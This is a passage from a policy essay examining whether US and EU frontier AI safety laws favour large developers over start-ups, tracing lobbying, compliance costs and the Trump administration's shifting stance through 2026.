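| California SB 1047 | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tunes one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, tests, yearly outside audit, no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | 10 percent of the model's computing cost for violations that cause harm or imminent danger, 30 percent for repeats | Never (vetoed) |
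| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a statement of who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
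| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

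The three state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. None of the three laws covers a hiring program that discriminates against women.

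SB 53 places lighter duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. When they release a model, they must publish a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Much of this would appear on an ordinary product page. They must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

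A large developer has much more to do. It has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls this "a very light-touch approach". The bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, and sets no standard for what the framework must achieve.

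SB 53 gives some support to the claim that companies write the rules. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the law's text, and the law made them mandatory. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises in it vague.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI safety laws. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides that cost into "pro rata shares" but gives no formula. If officials divided it equally, a company just over the threshold for a large developer would pay as much as Google.

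Illinois made the biggest addition by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The audits probably make Illinois the most expensive of the three states for a developer that already publishes a framework.

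### A $2 million cost

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs each developer it covers $2 million a year. The burden on a company depends heavily on its revenue and on whether the law exempts developers below some threshold.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without a threshold | Share of revenue with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 percent | None |
| $100 million | 2 percent | None |
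| $510 million | 0.39 percent | 0.39 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.004 percent | 0.004 percent |

With a threshold, the smallest company pays nothing. A company just over the threshold still pays about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does, but a cost of 0.39 percent of revenue is unlikely to put it out of business.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In this case, lobbying against the bill spared more companies from the heavier duties, which is the opposite of what one would expect if large companies were using safety laws to exclude smaller competitors.

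Fines can also burden smaller companies more. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion, so it would be a weak deterrent for the larger company. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The larger company could be fined $1.5 billion, but a company with €10 million in revenue could in principle be fined €15 million. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so they would be unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company.

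Revenue is also a crude measure of what a company can afford, so the laws now in force are generous even to start-ups that could easily pay to comply. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would impose only its lighter duties. SB 1047 would have covered the company in full because of what it spent on training. New York's original bill also used spending as a test, and an earlier State Senate text counted a company as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, including at least one model that cost more than $5 million.

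### What thresholds miss

A company below the threshold may still pay indirectly. If a developer with $50 billion in sales passed on its whole $2 million compliance cost to its customers, a start-up that spent $1 million a year on the developer's models would pay $40 more. Even if compliance cost fifty times as much, the start-up would pay only $2,000 more, so passed-on compliance costs don't explain how these laws could put small companies out of business.

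A law that kept a model off the market would do more damage. In 2024 Meta withheld new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European start-ups lost access to the models, although the dispute was mostly about data protection rather than AI safety. SB 53 does not require approval before release, so it is much less likely than a licensing law to keep models off the market.

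Customers can also pass a law's demands down to small suppliers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a law firm's guide for local businesses, warns that companies the law doesn't cover may still be affected through "vendor diligence and risk management expectations". A bank, for example, might ask a start-up for evidence that the model inside its product is safe. The start-up would have to get that evidence from its own supplier or pay to produce it, while a large software company could reuse the same evidence for thousands of customers.

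SB 1047 would not have covered a start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model, but it could have affected one indirectly. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that companies below the bill's cost limits would escape it almost entirely, apart from some whistleblower protections, and that only another law could change this. That was correct about the start-up's own duties, but the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm. A cautious developer could have met that duty by not releasing its weights, which would have hurt start-ups that depended on open-weight models.

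SB 53 largely avoids burdening small companies that fine-tune other developers' models. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so fine-tuning a downloaded model with little computing power does not bring it under the law. The first version of New York's law also covered some models distilled from larger ones, but the final version dropped this. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

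Fixed computing thresholds also cover cheaper models as time passes. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. By 2029 the same training would cost about $17 million. SB 1047 would have exempted the developer because it covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, an amount that rose with inflation. SB 53 would treat the company as a frontier developer, but it would have only the lighter duties if its revenue was low.

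The effect is greater in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower. On the same assumptions, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would cost $1.7 million by 2029, and the developer would face all the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, and the developer could try to persuade it that the model did not pose such a risk. But a small company would need lawyers to make its case, and investors complain about this kind of expense.

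Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, sees this as a reason to regulate companies instead of models. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that today's threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also points out that thresholds written before "reasoning" models would have missed some of the most capable systems, because developers improved those systems through further training after the main run. SB 53 partly addresses this by also counting later training.

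More efficient methods cause the opposite problem. If developers need fewer operations to produce the same abilities, a dangerous model can fall below a threshold that once would have covered it. A legislature can update the threshold, but this doesn't happen automatically. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

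### What happened to small companies under the GDPR

The newest AI laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The best available comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and economists have had years to study its effects.

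Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites to see which outside companies supplied them with advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because services owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

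Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy. The study relies heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could account for some of the fall.

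*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies with different amounts of exposure to European markets, before and after the law. Exposed companies' profits fell by 8 percent on average and their sales by 2 percent. Small technology companies' profits fell by nearly twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

These studies are good evidence that a broad law can hurt small companies more than large ones, even if large companies did not ask for it. They are much weaker evidence about SB 53, because it covers only companies that train some of the most computationally demanding models in the world, while the GDPR covers even a hairdresser with a list of customers. Under the GDPR, an app developer had to redesign its product or leave the market, but SB 53 does not require a start-up using a frontier model to file anything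 with California.

The study of websites is more relevant to indirect costs. Many small suppliers lost business because their customers used fewer companies and kept the famous ones. AI customers could do the same if a safety law made them nervous about lesser-known suppliers. A start-up could then lose sales to OpenAI even if it were fully exempt from the law. Concentration rose only temporarily, which suggests the effect may fade once customers understand the rules, though a start-up can run out of money in six months.

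The GDPR is a better guide to the effects of AI laws that cover everyone who uses the technology. The EU AI Act requires even small developers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to manage risks and document their systems, with some concessions. Laws against present harms, which progressives tend to prefer, may therefore cost small companies more than a frontier safety law does. The bans that the AI Now Institute wants would require less paperwork, but a start-up whose only product was banned would have to close.

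### Who wanted these laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI systems above some level of capability, though he also said he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source developers. His testimony is the best evidence for the libertarian argument, because the head of the leading company proposed a rule that would have required later competitors to get permission.

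But OpenAI was also lobbying for weaker rules in Europe. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials not to classify general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The AI Act's final text treated such models separately from high-risk uses, as OpenAI had wanted, although other companies and several governments had also pressed for lighter treatment.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the bill could slow progress and that the federal government should set the rules. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. According to the AI Now Institute, prominent Democrats spoke out against the bill, including eight members of Congress who told Newsom they were "very concerned" about California's innovation economy.

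Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that it was "not certain of this". The AI Now Institute treats this as evidence that even the most safety-minded company backed away from real regulation, but Anthropic may have been sincerely unsure about a complicated bill.

Newsom's reasons for the veto fit poorly with the exclusion claim. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Many of the bill's opponents, by contrast, complained that it would hurt start-ups.

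SB 53 was a weaker bill, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. By the last hearing, labour and civil society groups also supported it. Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group, sponsored the bill with two AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last amendments.

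In those amendments, legislators made substantial concessions to opponents. They dropped the requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also took assessments of internal use out of the public reports, leaving them in confidential summaries for the state. The committee's account shows that industry opposition helped to weaken the law, which is better evidence of corrosive capture than a count of lobbying meetings. It doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires showing that the stronger version was better for the public.

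Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved money for any developer subject to several sets of rules, but a company like OpenAI, which had already signed both, would have gained the most.

The New York bill went through similar changes. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes, which she signed into law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Davis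 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. The amended law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the fines by 90 percent. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

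OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the New York law after Hochul agreed the changes, while asking for federal legislation. OpenAI later endorsed safety legislation in 2026. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were funding a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the New York bill. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI's policy is, but they make it harder to describe the company as a supporter of strict rules.

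OpenAI's record fits the progressive version better than the libertarian one. The company called for regulation when it was hypothetical, opposed a demanding bill, and supported a law after its strongest provisions had been removed. A libertarian could reply that established companies came to accept these laws because they had already paid for safety teams and frameworks. That is plausible, but the laws exempt most of the competitors that libertarians say they shut out. The reply would be stronger if OpenAI had tried to lower the revenue threshold so that the laws covered more of those competitors.

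### Amodei's defence and Ball's doubt

Dario Amodei answered the libertarian charge in August 2026, after the investors Gavin Baker and David Sacks criticised Anthropic on a podcast. Fortune reports that he said the company tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and to rules that covered only the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive, and thought open-weight models only partly solved this because running them still takes computing power.

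SB 53, which Anthropic backed, supports his defence on small companies because its main duties apply to Anthropic but not to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His argument about slowing down the largest developers is less convincing, because a company that already publishes a safety framework can comply with SB 53 without delaying a model.

His defence is also less convincing for stricter rules. If the government could block a frontier model after safety tests, a new competitor would have to wait for approval just when it was ready to challenge Anthropic. Sacks objected that a testing agency would create "long queues". An exemption for companies behind the frontier would help them only until they caught up. Officials could publish clear tests and set short deadlines, which would matter more to a new competitor than a revenue threshold.

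Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, compared AI companies with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow food safety rules that are probably easier for large chains to meet. But a frontier model costs far more than a kitchen, and there are so few frontier developers that losing a few to regulation could leave almost none.

Ball has claimed more broadly that technology companies have rarely sought regulatory barriers against their competitors. Most of the lobbying described here supports him. Large companies or their trade associations opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI wanted Europe to regulate it less. Altman's request for licences is an obvious exception, and so is a proposal Mark Zuckerberg made to Congress in 2021. He suggested that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had systems to find and remove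 unlawful content. Facebook had already spent billions on such systems. But Zuckerberg also suggested adjusting the requirement to a platform's size, much as Amodei now defends exemptions for smaller companies.

Ball's word "rarely" allows for both exceptions, and even one successful barrier could do a lot of harm in an industry with so few leading companies. His claim is also about what companies ask for, whereas the GDPR studies suggest that Google gained from a law it had not written. Anthropic fits his generalisation least well, because it supported SB 53 while much of the industry resisted it. Sacks has directed his accusation of regulatory capture mainly at Anthropic.

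## How did the capture charge become a position of the second Trump administration?

David Sacks, an investor before he became an official, brought the investors' argument with him into the White House. Republican senators had already taken it up. At a hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024, J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio and himself a former venture capitalist, said he worried that chatbots would help predators reach children. But he also worried that such fears would lead to rules that "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". *Senate Hearing 118-732*, the U.S. Senate's transcript, records his complaint that the chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He thought that if Congress did as they asked, the law would serve them rather than consumers.

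Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, also a witness, told the senators that public bodies should decide how to test AI, so that companies did not "grade their own homework". Vance put his questions to Morgan Reed, who spoke for small software companies and agreed with him.

Eric Schmitt of Missouri went further than Vance. He saw an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and large technology companies to keep out competitors. He also suspected that Biden's officials wanted to use AI rules to silence their political opponents. This second accusation, which is unrelated to start-ups, became more important on the right over the next two years.

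Vance took the argument abroad as vice president, telling an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those "who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". The newsletter From the New World quotes him as saying that leaders should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers", borrowing "little tech" from Andreessen Horowitz, which uses it to mean start-ups.

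Vance's question was fair, but he did not name a rule that had failed his test. His description fits Sam Altman's 2023 request for licences, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed California's SB 1047 six months before the speech. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage thought Vance probably meant that any safety regulations should be very light.

### An accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

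Anthropic and the White House had other quarrels. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* mentions that Dario Amodei had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and that Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. Sacks pointed to Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris and his description of Trump as a "feudal warlord", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. These quarrels may explain Sacks's anger, but they are not evidence that California's law hurts start-ups.

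Clark called the attack "perplexing". In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He would have preferred a single federal standard, with thresholds to protect start-ups. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that sensible rules now could prevent the kind of overreaction that held back nuclear power.

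The charge about state laws was much too strong. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only about 3 percent of the state AI bills it covered in 2025 concerned frontier and foundation models, so no frontier developer could have been the main cause of the frenzy of state legislation. SB 53 also exempts small companies from its main duties. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, which doesn't fit well with the idea of an industry capturing its regulator.

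Sacks had better evidence for his claim that Anthropic wanted to shape the rules. Anthropic was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and it gave $20 million to a political group that wants stricter oversight of AI. Gizmodo had little sympathy for Sacks but agreed that capture was a real concern in AI, because technology companies had already lobbied states into passing privacy laws that the industry approved.

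By March 2026 Sacks was less sure of Anthropic's motive. He said on his podcast that the company wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. But MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he acknowledged ideology might explain this better than a wish to shut out competitors. If ideology was the motive, the rules he feared could still exclude start-ups, but he could no longer claim that Anthropic had invented its fears for profit.

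### Sacks leaves, and Mythos changes the argument

Sacks announced that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026. He had been a special government employee, limited to 130 days of service, which he did not serve consecutively. According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, makes recommendations. When Sacks attacked AI regulation after that date, he was therefore still a presidential adviser but no longer ran AI policy.

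Within weeks the White House was moving away from his view. Anthropic's Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing, had alarmed Vance, and in April he held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that he feared cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and told the executives that "we all need to work together on this". Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

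The White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. It had no specific legal power to enforce the request, but Anthropic had good reason not to worsen an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

In early May officials were considering an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release, but they then played this down. A White House official called talk of an order "speculation", according to Newsmax's *Trump Team Weighs Limited AI Oversight* (2026), and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the administration would rely on "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Sacks complained that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He thought it was not one if they used such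 tools to strengthen their defences.

Trump signed an order anyway on 2 June. It set up a voluntary system in which companies can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls the system an about-face for an administration that had wanted to leave developers alone.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users had reportedly got past the models' safeguards. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics. Both models were offline for more than two weeks. OpenAI also significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before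 releasing it.

It is not clear that AI companies persuaded the government to do any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that the June measures were excessive. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* credits national security officials, who had come to see the newest models as an immediate danger to the government's own data. Senator Mark Warner quoted the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified that claim, but it was much more concrete than a forecast of human extinction, and it did not come from a company selling AI.

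### "A DMV for AI"

The companies wanted something more predictable than a 90-minute deadline. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent technical experts would review AI models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power (Claims Journal, 2026). The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

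Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Wiles was reviewing the plan but Trump had not yet seen it.

Sacks attacked the idea in August. He said it would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait in line for tests, he argued, while China caught up. He called the "self-regulatory" label "a total fig leaf" because the body would report to the government and approve models before release, and he predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture".

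Delay is a serious objection, especially for a company with one product and little cash. But if the body answered to the government, the industry would not be regulating itself, and Sacks could not easily claim that companies would be writing their own rules. He might have done better to accept that the body was self-regulatory and criticize it for that. Bessent's plan would have given both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting the safety standards, and Hassabis's version had won praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who are usually rivals. It is reasonable to ask what competitors expect from a regulator they all like, though an obvious answer here is that they expected fewer surprises than they had faced in June.

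### Trump rejects guardrails and signs an accord

When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that their two companies are the frontier and so need nobody's permission to slow it. He says they already have commercial reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous lawsuits. If they insist on a new regulatory framework first, he says, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

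This test is fairer than most because it names something the companies could do to prove him wrong. But Anthropic and OpenAI could each fear that a competitor would overtake it during the pause, so either might sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that in late November Amodei said worries about security and alignment had led Anthropic to delay training its next model by six weeks or more. He also proposed giving the government power to stop both training and releases. Sacks replied that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

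Trump's opposition to regulation did not depend on the capture argument. In July 2025 he said that any guardrails would "have to be more brilliant than even the technology itself". By 14 September 2026, Axios reported, he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that it is voluntary and non-binding, and says that such self-regulation is "tantamount today to no regulation". A progressive could easily see the accord as the kind of arrangement companies ask for when they want to avoid a law. A libertarian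 has less to object to, since a start-up can ignore it.

The administration was also investigating some of the companies it had just praised. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, opposed an antitrust waiver for AI companies, and on 30 September an official at the agency confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. The inquiry does not mean the agency had found wrongdoing, and it could end without charges.

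On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he knows how a government agency supervises an industry's own regulator. But his current job suggests that the White House still saw advanced AI mainly as a security problem.

After Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal department of AI and require it to approve every frontier model. He said officials would use this power to demand that models suppress "disinformation", creating a "surveillance and censorship state". The Sanders and Casar bill does propose such a department. But before the election, the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were already negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block models and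 let companies challenge its decisions in federal court.

### What the populist right adds

The investors' argument is mostly about the costs of compliance. Many conservatives also object to the people who would sit on the regulator or advise it, and to the people who pay them.

Much of their hostility is towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. The newsletter From the New World calls the AI safety movement "almost entirely funded" by Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried invested heavily in Anthropic before he was convicted of fraud, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also an early investor. The newsletter argues that Bankman-Fried asked Congress for strict cryptocurrency rules to hurt his competitors, and that the AI industry copied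 him.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson made a more specific case in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Amodei had named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as the kind of group that should get desks and access badges inside AI companies. Erickson expects Congress to turn this proposal into a federal approval process, with advisers from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund. He also notes that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning, once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, and that the first three accounts to spread the warning belonged to groups that had received money from Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

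Wilcox (2026), writing for The Blaze, extends the charge to former Biden officials and the press. Anthropic has hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who both worked on AI policy under Biden. Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms to report on AI. Wilcox argues that donors, officials and reporters belong to one network that is shaping the debate over open-source AI.

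Some of the details are unreliable. Erickson says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, while Wilcox says Tallinn did. Erickson also says Sanders introduced his bill to create a new AI agency within days of Coxon's resignation, as though one had led to the other, but Sanders and Casar had announced their plan five days before Coxon resigned.

The financial links are real and deserve attention, but they are consistent with two different explanations. In the first, donors promote fear of AI to protect their shares. Wilcox puts Anthropic's valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion, which would make a 1 percent stake worth $15 billion, so even very expensive advocacy could pay for itself. In the second, people who already feared AI invested in the company that seemed most worried about it and gave money to groups that shared their concern. The second explanation fits the chronology better,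 because effective altruists were funding research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Wilcox also implies it when he blames a "dysfunctional worldview", since greed alone would be enough to explain donors protecting their shares.

Erickson's point about METR holds whichever story is true. An inspector whose funders own part of a company should not decide whether that company's competitors may release their models. A conflict-of-interest rule like the one Illinois wrote for its auditors could prevent this.

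Hiring former officials is an example of the revolving door between government and industry, but former Biden White House staff are unlikely to have had much influence over Trump's White House. People also move from industry into government. Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped to write federal AI policy and now advises the president on it.

### Bannon and Hawley want the companies restrained

Sacks, the White House's AI czar, thinks that AI companies exaggerate the danger to win power over their competitors. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, distrusts the companies at least as much but takes the danger seriously. His position is closer to Bernie Sanders's than to Sacks's. In October 2025, the month Sacks attacked Anthropic, Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could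 be built safely.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has tried to restrain AI companies by law. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which is roughly the permissioning regime that Sacks warns against. Hawley's GUARD Act would require AI companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. Technology companies widely oppose it, but the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance it in spring 2026. In September Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

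Hawley and Sacks could both claim to want to stop large technology companies from getting their way. Sacks thinks the companies get their way when Congress passes a safety law, while Hawley thinks they usually get it when Congress does nothing. Most of the lobbying in the previous three years, including the fight over SB 1047, is evidence for Hawley's view.

The split extends beyond senators and investors. The Trump administration worked to kill AI bills that Republican politicians had backed in several Republican states, including Florida, Utah and Tennessee. Ma (2026) reports that when Sanders proposed public ownership of half of the leading AI companies, Sacks opposed the idea but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes.

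### Did the administration act on the charge?

At first, the administration's actions fit the capture charge. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. In December he signed an order against state AI laws, which Sacks defended by saying that fifty sets of rules would be hard for small companies. But Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the order followed months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks and Trump may well have wanted the order anyway, but two of the largest AI developers had asked the government for less regulation and got it. Progressives call this corrosive capture, and it is nearly the reverse of what Vance described in Paris.

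The administration's policy most clearly matched the capture charge in August 2026, when the White House was settling the details of its voluntary reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models from review. An official who believed that safety reviews protect closed developers from cheaper open competitors would have insisted on this exemption.

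The treatment of Anthropic had little to do with protecting start-ups. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government used its power as a customer to punish one large developer, which probably benefited its large rivals.

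The events of June are the hardest to reconcile with the charge. Sacks had objected to making companies get Washington's permission to release a model, but the day after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, he defended the administration and said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He could distinguish an emergency order about a known fault from a standing approval requirement, but an agency with published rules would have had to give reasons and allow an appeal. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) was more consistent, criticising both the government's controls and the technology companies that ask for regulation.

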